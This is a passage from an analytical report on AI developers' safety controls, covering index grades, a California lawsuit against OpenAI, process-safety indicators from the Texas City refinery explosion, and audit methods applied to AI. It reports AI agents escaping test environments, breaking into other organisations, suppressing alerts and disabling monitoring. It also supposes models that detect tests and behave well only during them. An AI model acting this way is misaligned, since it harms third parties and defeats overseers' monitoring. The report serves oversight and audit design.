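The Institute's reviewers found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds can put a developer at a disadvantage when rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. A single company's pause might indeed achieve little. But if every company makes its caution depend on the others, none has to act first, and whenever one lowers its standards, the rest have a reason to do the same.

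The panel's average grade for Anthropic's framework rose from a C+ to a B- after the company's change, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers praised the new framework's detailed thresholds and its provision for outsiders to review risk reports. They may have thought these outweighed the lost commitment, or the change in the panel may have raised the average. The higher grade could also be defended on the grounds that a modest promise a company will keep is arguably better than a bold one it would abandon under pressure. But someone who used the grade to find out whether Anthropic had weakened its most important commitment would have got the wrong answer.

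Broken promises are harder for a scorer to catch than weakened ones, because the text stays the same. The clearest example is xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitment to disclose risk assessments publicly, which tied for the highest mark of any developer. The missing model card did not lower the score because SaferAI assessed only the framework. xAI's draft framework had contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking when it was released in July 2025, according to figures that Stelling and colleagues take from AI Lab Watch. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4.

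The Institute was better placed to detect this kind of failure because it grades the assessments companies carried out. It gave xAI a D for Risk Assessment in winter 2025 and told the company to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. The grade fell to a D- in summer 2026.

### What is public about safety staff

None of this shows whether the companies had enough people to operate their controls. To judge that, outsiders would need the number of reviewers per launch at two dates. No developer publishes that number, so outsiders have to rely on news about teams and departures.

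OpenAI is the best-known case. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is evidence that OpenAI lost capacity, but mostly for research. Some of the staff moved to other teams at OpenAI, where they may or may not have reviewed models before release.

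OpenAI's index grade then rose from a D+ in 2024 to a C+ a year later. The Institute published its first edition about seven months after OpenAI dissolved the team, so that loss of capacity came before the rise, not during it. No public information shows whether OpenAI hired more or fewer reviewers in 2025 than it lost in 2024.

Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers in August 2026 is unusual because its size is known. The move is large and shows that a company can shift staff quickly when it decides to. But its effect depends on the size of the review team, which 150 people could double or increase by only a tenth. It also depends on how long the engineers stay, whether they have the right skills, and whether any of them can stop a launch. The transfer took place after the index's evidence cutoff, so no published edition reflects it.

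OpenAI also promised more resources after the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is "investing significantly more" so that it can intervene faster when models misbehave. That may well be true, but without a figure or a baseline, nobody outside the company can check whether it kept the promise.

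There is even less evidence for the other companies. The Institute's reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. At Alibaba Cloud, they noted two layers of staff, one working on the company's models and one on security across the group, but gave no headcount. The index covers departures mainly in its whistleblowing indicators, where a firing counts as evidence about whether staff can speak up, and does not measure how many people remain to do the work.

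Former employees could fill some of these gaps, since they know how many reviewers there were and how often managers overruled the reviewers. Whether they talk depends partly on their contracts. Anthropic promised in its May 2025 policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. The Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Meta is also the only company in the table whose score rose. It published a fuller framework and reported more tests, but outsiders can't tell whether the staff doing this work grew at the same rate.

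The evidence therefore does not show that any developer's score rose while its safety capacity fell. OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 and Meta in 2026 come closest, but in each case evidence is missing for one of the two changes. This is weak reassurance, because companies do not publish the evidence needed to find such a case. The incidents suggest that some controls were too weak for the models that companies were testing, but they do not show that capacity fell. Controls could be too weak even while safety teams grew, if the work grew faster.

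### California's suit against OpenAI

A government with the power to demand documents can find out more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, the company told the public that these tests were tightly controlled and constantly monitored, but in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. He also blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports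 that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation.

If the allegation about missed signs is true, OpenAI had a control on paper that did not operate, but the cause would still be unknown. OpenAI may have had too few people watching, enough people with poor tools, or alerts that the agents could interfere with. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that in October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Hiring more reviewers would not help much if the alerts never reached them.

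OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published, and said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness even when it is unsure whether an incident matters. OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside evaluators in the week of the suit.

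OpenAI has a point about being singled out, given that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. But other companies having the same problem doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about how closely it supervised its tests. Whether it did depends on what the company said and what its staff were doing at the time, which internal records should help to establish.

The state is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers misled, and the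 orders could matter more than the money.

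## Indicators that track whether controls are operating

Managers who want to know whether a control is weakening need to measure the control itself. A count of incidents changes only after a control has failed, and a published framework may not change at all. OpenAI, for example, learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, days after losing control of its agents.

Companies that handle explosive or toxic chemicals distinguish leading indicators, which show the state of a safeguard before anything goes wrong, from lagging indicators, which count failures that have already happened. For example, the share of safety valves inspected on schedule is a leading indicator, and the number of leaks is a lagging one.

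### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without draining any. A gauge showed the liquid level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

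Six days earlier, the head of the refinery had told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". BP judged safety mainly by the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. Most such injuries come from simple accidents like falls, so a refinery can lower its injury rate while its pipes corrode. BP executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

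The refinery also collected figures on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases, and these were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety actions completed fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. Staff had completed only 33% of the actions from incident investigations at the end of 2004. BP had also cut the central training department from 28 people to eight. A refinery business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

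Some of the rise in leaks could reflect better reporting, though the Board found that staff often didn't report serious near misses. BP had removed the completion rate from its bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since then. Perhaps staff did less of the work once it no longer counted toward their bonuses. But the Board also found that staff habitually ticked off steps they hadn't carried out, so the earlier rate of 95% may have included work that was never done.

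BP then commissioned the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined safety management at all five of BP's American refineries but did not investigate the causes of the explosion. It concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance", as quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. A summary by the U.S. Department of Energy (2007) described the result as a false sense of confidence. The panel recommended that BP develop both leading and lagging indicators of process safety.

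Better indicators alone might not have prevented the explosion, since BP already had several that pointed to trouble. Its managers heard about the falling completion rate in September 2004 but added it to the refinery's goals only shortly before the explosion.

### Pairs and tiers

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, had investigated earlier accidents at another BP refinery, in Grangemouth, Scotland. It then worked with the chemical industry on a guide, *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006). The guide advises companies to give each critical control one lagging indicator and at least one leading indicator, an approach it calls "dual assurance".

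Managers first describe what the control should achieve. For an inspection programme, the aim might be that no safety-critical equipment breaks down because of wear. The lagging indicator is the number of such breakdowns, and the leading indicator is the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule. Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the level at which senior managers must hear about a shortfall. HSE wants the management team to set the tolerance, because the person who runs the inspections would otherwise decide when to report their own failure.

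The two indicators can give conflicting results. If inspections are on schedule but equipment keeps wearing out, HSE concludes the programme probably doesn't work. If inspections are late but nothing breaks, HSE suspects the company is measuring the wrong thing, such as attendance at induction courses instead of skill at a particular job.

That second inference is dangerous when failures are rare. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three quarters of startups. None of those startups ended in a comparable disaster, so a manager who counted only explosions could have decided that the level didn't matter. HSE recommends counting near misses and other control failures as lagging events, even if nobody gets hurt. By that standard, an AI developer would count every agent that gets out of its test environment,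 including those that do nothing afterward.

HSE also recommends using only a few indicators, because busy managers lose interest in long lists. It tells companies to review the set every few years and gives a loss of staff or competence as one reason to change it.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refining industry had no standard process safety indicators and published very little about its performance. It recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, and the steelworkers' union develop a standard together. The union and two others left the drafting group in August 2009, according to a presentation by Keim, and API published the standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, the following year. Now in its third edition, it sorts indicators into four tiers.

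| Tier | What it counts | Who defines it | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of hazardous material with greater consequences | API | Public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | API | Public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Each company | Internal |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of the management system | Each company | Internal |

In testimony for API, Keim listed examples of Tier 4 indicators, including completed safety actions, training done on schedule, checks on safety-critical equipment and emergency drills. These indicators are the closest to administrative capacity, but they are meant for internal use. Outsiders could not easily compare them because each company writes its own definitions, which is reasonable since refineries with different equipment need different checks. But this leaves the public with counts of releases, which reveal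 a weakness only after it has caused a release.

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, says leading indicators give managers a chance to act on developing problems but warns that they are "not predictive of the future".

### Linking danger to safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's criteria, adapted indicators of this kind to AI. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the monthly number of conversations in which users get round a model's restrictions.

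Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator, which makes a framework's if-then rules measurable. Once a model reaches the risk threshold, the developer must meet the control threshold or stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a test of hacking skills. If a model scored 60%, its developer would need to meet the third of RAND's security levels to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

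The 1% is the risk tolerance, the most risk the developer will accept. It links the two thresholds. Suppose a model would have a yearly chance R of causing a disaster if it had no safeguards, and that a safeguard which stops a given share of dangerous attempts reduces this chance by the same share. To keep the risk within a tolerance T, the safeguard has to stop at least

1 − T / R

of the attempts. With a tolerance of 1% and an unprotected risk of 5%, it has to stop 80%. If the next model is more capable and the unprotected risk is 20%, it has to stop 95%. A safeguard that still stops 90% of attempts was good enough for the old model but isn't for the new one, even though nothing about the safeguard has changed.

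Finding R is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate the probability of each step between a model's ability and the eventual harm, but they concede that connecting a test score to an amount of risk remains difficult. The calculation also needs a tolerance, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers had fully defined one.

Developers also have to keep measuring, because attackers can find new ways around a safeguard, and a model can become more dangerous after release when someone connects it to better tools. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor both indicators during training and after deployment. A control that depends on people can also weaken when those people leave or have too much to do.

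### Five measures for an AI developer

An AI developer could calculate the following measures from records it probably already has or could easily start to keep.

| Measure | Formula | Effect of a fall in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time per launch | Hours of qualified review ÷ launches | Falls |
| Time from alert to human decision | Time of decision − time of alert, averaged over all alerts | Rises, often suddenly |
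| Findings closed on time | Findings closed by their due date ÷ findings due | Falls |
| Incidents first found by insiders | Incidents that staff or internal monitoring found first ÷ all known incidents | Falls, but with a delay |
| Detection rate on planted cases | Planted cases that reviewers caught ÷ planted cases | Falls if reviewers are rushed |

Reviewer time per launch measures review capacity, as in the earlier example of the hypothetical company whose checklist score rose. A developer could inflate it by counting people who attend review meetings but can't stop a launch, or by counting five releases as one launch. An average can also hide a launch that nobody reviewed, so the lowest figure of the year is worth reporting too.

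The time from alert to decision can give a sharper warning because of how queues behave. In the simplest textbook model, the average wait, including the time spent on the alert itself, is

1 / (alerts the team can handle per day − alerts that arrive per day)

in days. A team that works around the clock, can handle 100 alerts a day and receives 80 will take an average of 1/20 of a day, or 72 minutes. If it loses enough people that it can handle only 85, the average rises to 1/5 of a day, or almost five hours. A 15% cut in capacity has quadrupled the delay. But a team that could handle 200 alerts a day would barely notice the same cut, as its average would go from 12 minutes to 16. The measure is therefore most useful when a team is already close to its limit.

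The time a team takes to respond to alerts is easy to manipulate. The team can make its monitoring software less sensitive so that fewer alerts arrive, or count an automatic acknowledgement as a decision. Even honest staff can produce a misleading figure if they leave out alerts that nobody has dealt with. Those alerts have no response time yet, so a team that abandons its oldest cases will appear to get faster. Including open alerts at their current age fixes this.

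Texas City shows both how the share of findings closed on time can be used as an indicator and how it can mislead. If 100 findings are due and staff have closed 79, a manager who postpones the deadlines for 15 of the others leaves only 85 due, which raises the rate from 79% to 93% without anyone fixing anything. Measuring against the original deadlines prevents this, but staff can still mark a finding closed without fixing the problem, or record fewer findings in the first place. An understaffed team may record fewer without meaning to deceive anyone, because it has less time to look for problems.

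The share of incidents first found by insiders is a lagging indicator of whether a company can detect its own failures. When monitoring weakens, the share falls only once outsiders discover what insiders missed, which may take months. It is also of little use for incidents that stay inside the company's network, where outsiders can't notice them. A company can raise the share by recording many trivial incidents that its own staff caught. California's attorney general counted 80-odd incidents at OpenAI, and it is not known who discovered most of them. If outsiders had found only the Hugging Face attack, the company's share would have been about 99%, which would have been misleading. The measure should count only incidents above a minimum severity, and readers need to see the cases that insiders missed.

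### What planted cases can show

Testers can measure detection directly by secretly inserting test cases into reviewers' normal work. A test case might be a realistic record of an agent trying to switch off its own monitoring. Because the testers know how many cases they inserted, they can count the ones reviewers missed, which is impossible with real incidents that nobody has discovered.

The share of planted cases caught reflects review capacity only if a catch requires a person to reach the right decision in time. If software flags a case but no one has time to read the alert, the control has failed, yet a measure of the software alone would show a success. That measure would stay the same even if the company dismissed every reviewer. A developer could also get a good result by planting obvious cases, warning the reviewers or training the software on the same examples.

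Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted cases, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. That range includes both thresholds from the earlier example, in which the old model needed a safeguard that stops 80% of attempts and the new one needed 95%. If detection were the safeguard, this result would not show whether it was good enough for either model.

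Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 would be inconclusive, because its interval extends down to about 83%. Reviewers would have to catch 72 cases in a row to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%. With 180 catches out of 200, the rate is still 90%, but the interval narrows to roughly 85% to 94%, which is enough to conclude that detection meets the lower requirement and misses the higher one.

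Small samples also make it hard to compare results over time. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 cases in January and 15 of 20 in September, after half the team has left. With so few cases, the drop from 90% to 75% could easily be chance. A manager would have a much stronger reason to act if they also knew that reviewer time per launch had halved and that decisions were taking four times as long.

These intervals assume that planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones. If real agents hide their actions better than the tester does, the true detection rate could lie below the whole interval, and planting more cases of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

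### What developers publish

Outsiders still lack most of the figures they would need, including reviewers per launch and serious incidents per agent run.

The claim of constant monitoring that California attributes to OpenAI concerns only coverage, the share of activity that someone or something watches. Coverage is one of three things that have to go right. The share of dangerous actions that a company stops is roughly

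coverage × detection rate × share of detected actions that a person stops in time

A company that monitors everything, detects 70% of dangerous actions and stops 80% of those in time will stop 56% of all dangerous actions. A company that monitors only 90% of activity, but detects 95% of the dangerous actions within it and stops 95% of those in time, will stop 81%. Ignoring or missing signs of an escape, as the state alleges OpenAI did, would be a failure of detection or response.

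OpenAI reported in October on agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which makes monitoring coverage uncertain. Response-time figures leave out suppressed alerts, so the average can look excellent. Planted cases could expose the problem, but only if they pass through the systems an agent could tamper with.

The state's count of incidents is the closest thing to a measure of whether OpenAI's controls are operating, but calculating a rate from it requires the number of agent runs.

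Anthropic built its February 2026 policy around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work. Both are more promising places for operating figures than the framework itself. The obvious measure for the Roadmap is the share of goals that Anthropic meets by their original dates, which is close to what Texas City tracked and then neglected. A Risk Report, which the policy allows outsiders to review, could give each safeguard's detection rate and the number of test cases behind it. Readers need that number because a 90% detection rate is much less certain when it is based on 20 cases than on 2,000.

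Developers have some legitimate reasons to keep such figures private. A published detection rate for one kind of attack could help attackers choose another, and companies with different products will define a launch or an alert differently. Under API's standard, similar indicators also stay internal. But a developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing only how its own figures change under fixed definitions, and how often they go outside the tolerances its management has set. Readers couldn't use this information to rank companies, but they could see whether review time was falling as launches increased.

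## How an auditor tests an internal control

A developer that publishes its own review times or detection rates is still assessing itself. Financial auditors have a detailed method for checking whether a control does what the company claims. Much of this method would also work for an AI developer's safety controls, but the part that relies on sampling fails for the worst risks.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, did much to shape how auditors test internal controls. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains that section 404 requires the managers of every public company to assess its controls over financial reporting each year. An outside auditor must then report on that assessment, unless the company is small or recently listed.

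Internal controls over financial reporting are everyday procedures, such as having a second person approve each large payment. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes their purpose as reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, and treats them as one part of internal control more broadly. Companies usually judge them against a framework from COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance associations. The framework has five components: the control environment (the example that the people in charge set), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. It also covers operations and legal compliance, so an AI developer could use it for safety.

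The same act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors, and the board adopted its current standard for this work, *AS 2201*, in 2007. Under the standard, the auditor identifies a risk, selects a control that addresses it, tests that control, and uses the results to form an opinion.

### From the risk to the design

The auditor begins with the company's overall risks, works down to the accounts where a serious error is plausible, and asks "what could go wrong?" in each.

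To test the earlier rule that a named reviewer must sign off a model's risk assessment before internal use, the auditor would look for ways a dangerous model could be used anyway. An engineer might start the model without asking, or a team might label it an update to avoid the rule. The reviewer might see only a flattering summary, or a director might overrule her. Engineers might also retrain the model after she has signed, so that she never judged the version in use.

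Next, the auditor identifies the controls that deal with these possibilities. The developer might rely on a software lock that blocks access until the reviewer signs, on the reviewer's own judgement, and on a rule about who can overrule her. If two controls do the same job, the auditor doesn't have to test both. But the PCAOB wants auditors to consider whether senior managers can override the controls, because a lock is of little use if a director can have it switched off.

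The auditor then usually does a walkthrough, following one case from start to finish with the same documents and systems that staff use. Here, the auditor follows one model from the end of training to its first internal user and asks people at each stage what the rule requires of them. The auditor can learn little from a single case about how often the control works, but can find a missing step. For instance, researchers might be able to load a model onto a separate group of computers that the lock doesn't cover.

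That would be a flaw in the control's design effectiveness, which is whether the control would prevent or detect the failure if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as written. Everyone could follow the rule and a model could still run without review. A rule that shows the reviewer only a summary from the team that wants the model would have a similar flaw. People who score published frameworks can sometimes spot this second flaw, but they would almost never find the first, because companies don't describe their computer networks in their safety policies.

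### Testing whether the control operated

A control operates effectively if people carry it out as designed and have the authority and competence to do so properly. Under the PCAOB standard, a control has a deficiency in operation if the person performing it lacks either, even if every form is signed. Testing for this comes much closer to measuring administrative capacity than a checklist does.

That definition doesn't mention hours, but the standard lists changes in workload and key staff among the factors that can make a control riskier, and auditors need more evidence for riskier controls. In the earlier example, the reviewer had lost her analysts and most of her time by September, although the log looked no different. An auditor who followed the standard would have a reason to test the September reviews more thoroughly.

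The standard ranks four kinds of evidence by how much they ordinarily reveal, from least to most.

| Evidence | Use on the sign-off rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the reviewer how she decides | She may describe the rule instead of her practice |
| Observation | Watch her review a model | She may take more care with someone watching |
| Inspection | Read the forms, test results and access records | A thorough form can follow a careless review |
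| Re-performance | Have a second expert repeat the review | Both may rely on a test that was too easy |

An auditor can never conclude that a control works from inquiry (asking staff about it) alone. Outside scorers rely on policies and survey answers, which are at best written inquiry.

Before choosing which sign-offs to inspect, the auditor has to check that the list of models in internal use is complete. A model that skipped review won't be in the review team's log, so the auditor should build the list from records the team doesn't control, such as computing bills, stored model files and access permissions. Suppose the log has 40 models, all with sign-offs, but the other records show 46 in use. Six models, or 13%, had no review, and checking all 40 sign-offs would not have revealed them.

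For each model in the sample, the auditor compares the time of the signature with the time of first use. A signature that came two days late is an exception even if the model was harmless. The auditor also checks that the reviewer signed off the same version that staff are using. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests a similar check before public release, using cryptography to confirm that the model in use matches the one the company tested. Then the auditor reads the reviewer's reasoning. If a dozen forms contain the same paragraph, or a form cites a test that was still running when the reviewer signed, the signatures are weak evidence of a careful review.

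An auditor re-performs a review by giving a second expert the raw results and asking for a judgement before showing them the first reviewer's. The time the second expert takes is also evidence. If they need four days to reach the conclusion that the first reviewer reached in an afternoon, the first reviewer may have been right without having had enough time to be sure.

Finally, the auditor checks whether the company has ever complied with a reviewer's refusal to approve a model. The paper on internal audit suggests looking for documented cases where a company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision, and for models that the company deployed despite unresolved objections. The auditor can check the access records after each refusal to see whether the model stayed out of use. If the reviewer has never refused a model, the auditor could find out what would happen by arranging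 a drill with a model that ought to fail, much like the planted cases described earlier.

A control doesn't have to be perfect to pass, since the aim is reasonable assurance, not certainty. But the PCAOB requires the auditor to test it directly, and finding no errors in the accounts isn't enough to show that it works.

### How many cases to check

If a control fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no failures is

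(1 − p)^n

An auditor who finds no failures in 59 randomly selected cases can say with 95% confidence that the control's failure rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of finding no failures in 59 cases would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. Showing that the rate is below a lower threshold, such as 1%, requires a much larger sample.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
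|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

The number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the auditor wants to rule out. If one of the 59 sign-offs came late, the auditor could only say that the rate was below about 7.8%, and would need 93 cases with no more than one exception to show that it was below 5%.

If a developer has 46 models in internal use, an auditor has little need to sample, because they can check every model. A full check would establish whether the control failed last year. It would be weaker evidence about next year, because even 46 models without a failure are consistent with an underlying failure rate of up to about 6%, and the rate could rise if reviewers leave.

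Random sampling also gives every case the same chance of selection, regardless of risk. If a larger developer has 400 models in use and two of them are dangerous, a random sample of 59 has only a 27% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should check the sign-off for every model that came near a danger threshold and sample the rest, in line with the PCAOB instruction to focus on the areas of highest risk.

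This doesn't solve the problem of rare catastrophic failures, because people may not know in advance which cases are dangerous. An accountant can deal with rare large errors by checking every large payment, but an agent run that ends in a break-in may look ordinary until the break-in happens. A company in an earlier example had ten serious incidents in a year of a million agent runs. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have only a 3% chance of including one. Even 300,000 clean runs would show only that the rate was below one in 100,000, which still allows almost ten incidents a year.

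Sampling is also reliable only if the cases an auditor checks resemble the ones the auditor doesn't check. Suppose a model can recognise a test and always behaves well during one, but misbehaves in 2% of its ordinary runs. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.1%. Running more tests would increase the auditor's confidence in this wrong conclusion, because the model would pass those too.

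People can also behave differently when they expect a test, so the PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year. Surprise may not work against a model that can recognize a test from its content. Auditors could sample records of ordinary use instead, but only if the records are complete and agents can't tamper with them. The company itself could also deceive auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, and only the highest would rule out such deception.

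### Grading what the auditor finds

Financial auditors sort deficiencies by severity. The worst is a material weakness, which leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect an important error in the accounts. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting. Severity depends on how likely an error is and how large it could be, not on whether one has happened.

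The auditor would ask how dangerous the six models that skipped review could have been. The gap might be minor if all six were small and well understood, but it would be serious if any could have been close to a danger threshold, even if no harm followed. Another control, such as running all six on isolated computers, might compensate, but only if it were strong enough to prevent the harm by itself.

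Accountants can express a material error as an amount of money, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. An auditor and a developer could therefore agree on every fact about the six models and still disagree about whether those facts amount to a material weakness.

When the definition is clear, the grading is much stricter than a scorecard's. The PCAOB standard requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion if there is even one material weakness, however good the other controls are. A company with 19 sound controls and one material weakness would score 95% on an equally weighted checklist but fail the audit. In the early years of section 404, companies that disclosed material weaknesses often blamed a shortage of qualified accountants, so an adverse opinion can reflect a lack of capacity.

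Auditors also treat missing evidence differently from scorers. If a company restricts their work, auditors have to withdraw or decline to give an opinion, whereas a scorer who cannot see inside a company still has to give it a mark.

The published opinion applies to one date, usually the end of the financial year, and includes a warning that controls may deteriorate afterwards. The auditor reports significant deficiencies in writing to the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts, but doesn't have to publish them. A company can therefore receive a clean opinion and still have a long private list of lesser problems.

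### Reports on design, reports on operation and certificates

Customers of technology companies more often see a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over areas such as security and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often three months to a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

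For the sign-off rule, an auditor could correctly conclude in a Type 1 report dated 31 January that the form and the lock were well designed, even if the reviewer never reviewed another model after that date. A Type 2 report covering January to September would at least require the auditor to test sign-offs from those months. The PCAOB makes the same distinction for reports on suppliers that handle part of a company's accounts, and treats a report without tests of the controls as no evidence that they operated.

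ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting mistakes. A company can get a certificate if an outside certifier finds that its management system meets the standard. The certifier looks for evidence that the system is in use, so the certificate is more informative than a published policy. But it covers the system as a whole and doesn't show how many sign-offs the certifier checked or how many were late.

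A Type 2 report can be equally unhelpful if it covers the wrong controls. A developer could have an excellent report on who can see customers' data but no outside check on its model reviews. In December 2025, the paper on internal audit noted that AI developers disclose SOC 2 and ISO certificates, but found little evidence of outside checks on their governance as a whole or on whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

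### How often control audits miss weaknesses

Even in finance, where the rules are settled and the auditors experienced, audits often miss serious weaknesses. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority (32.4%, according to Rice and Weber's summary of the research) had acknowledged those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and the proportion fell over time. The other companies and their auditors had mostly reported that the controls were effective.

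A 2023 study that GAO describes reported almost the same figure. Of the companies that later corrected their accounts, 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before, and 66% had received a favourable one.

These figures probably overstate how often control audits fail. If an auditor finds a weakness and the company fixes it before any serious error, the company never has to correct its accounts, so it never enters the sample. Weaknesses are also easier to see in hindsight, and auditors treat a correction as a sign of a material weakness. On the other hand, the studies leave out companies with weak controls whose errors never came to light. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies that did not correct their accounts.

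They also found that companies were more likely to report existing weaknesses when their auditors had put in more effort, or when the auditor or management had recently changed. Companies that needed outside capital or paid their auditors more for other services were less likely to report them. This suggests that incentives explain some of the missed weaknesses, and that better testing methods alone would not find them all.

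Companies may even be better off not disclosing weaknesses in their controls. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises a later study of 659 companies that corrected their accounts, of which 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand. Regulators were about 6% more likely to take action against those 134 companies, and shareholders were 5 to 10% more likely to sue them. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it. An AI developer that reported a weak control shortly before an incident could be in the same position.

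Evidence that control audits improve reporting is mixed. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in operating performance because they left weaknesses unfixed. It also estimates that a further $935 million fall in their market value was delayed because they had not disclosed weak controls. The $935 million is not a loss to the economy, since the shares would have fallen anyway, but anyone who bought them before the fall paid too much.

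In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million from having an auditor test their internal controls. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, since updated) compared companies below the threshold with those just above it, before and after the change. It found no evidence that the exempt companies had more material weaknesses or more errors in their accounts. The count of weaknesses is poor evidence, because a company may find fewer when no auditor tests its controls. The count of errors is more convincing, though companies could have kept good habits from the years when they had control audits.

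The costs are easier to measure. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. The SEC seems to think the audits are not worth their cost for many more companies. Foley's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed a wider exemption in May. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports that the SEC estimates this exemption would newly cover 26.7% of registered companies.

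An audit of AI safety controls would probably miss at least as much as a financial audit does, because auditors would have no agreed definition of a material weakness and few past failures to learn from. It could still find problems that no scorecard can, such as the six models missing from the log.

### Internal audit at AI developers

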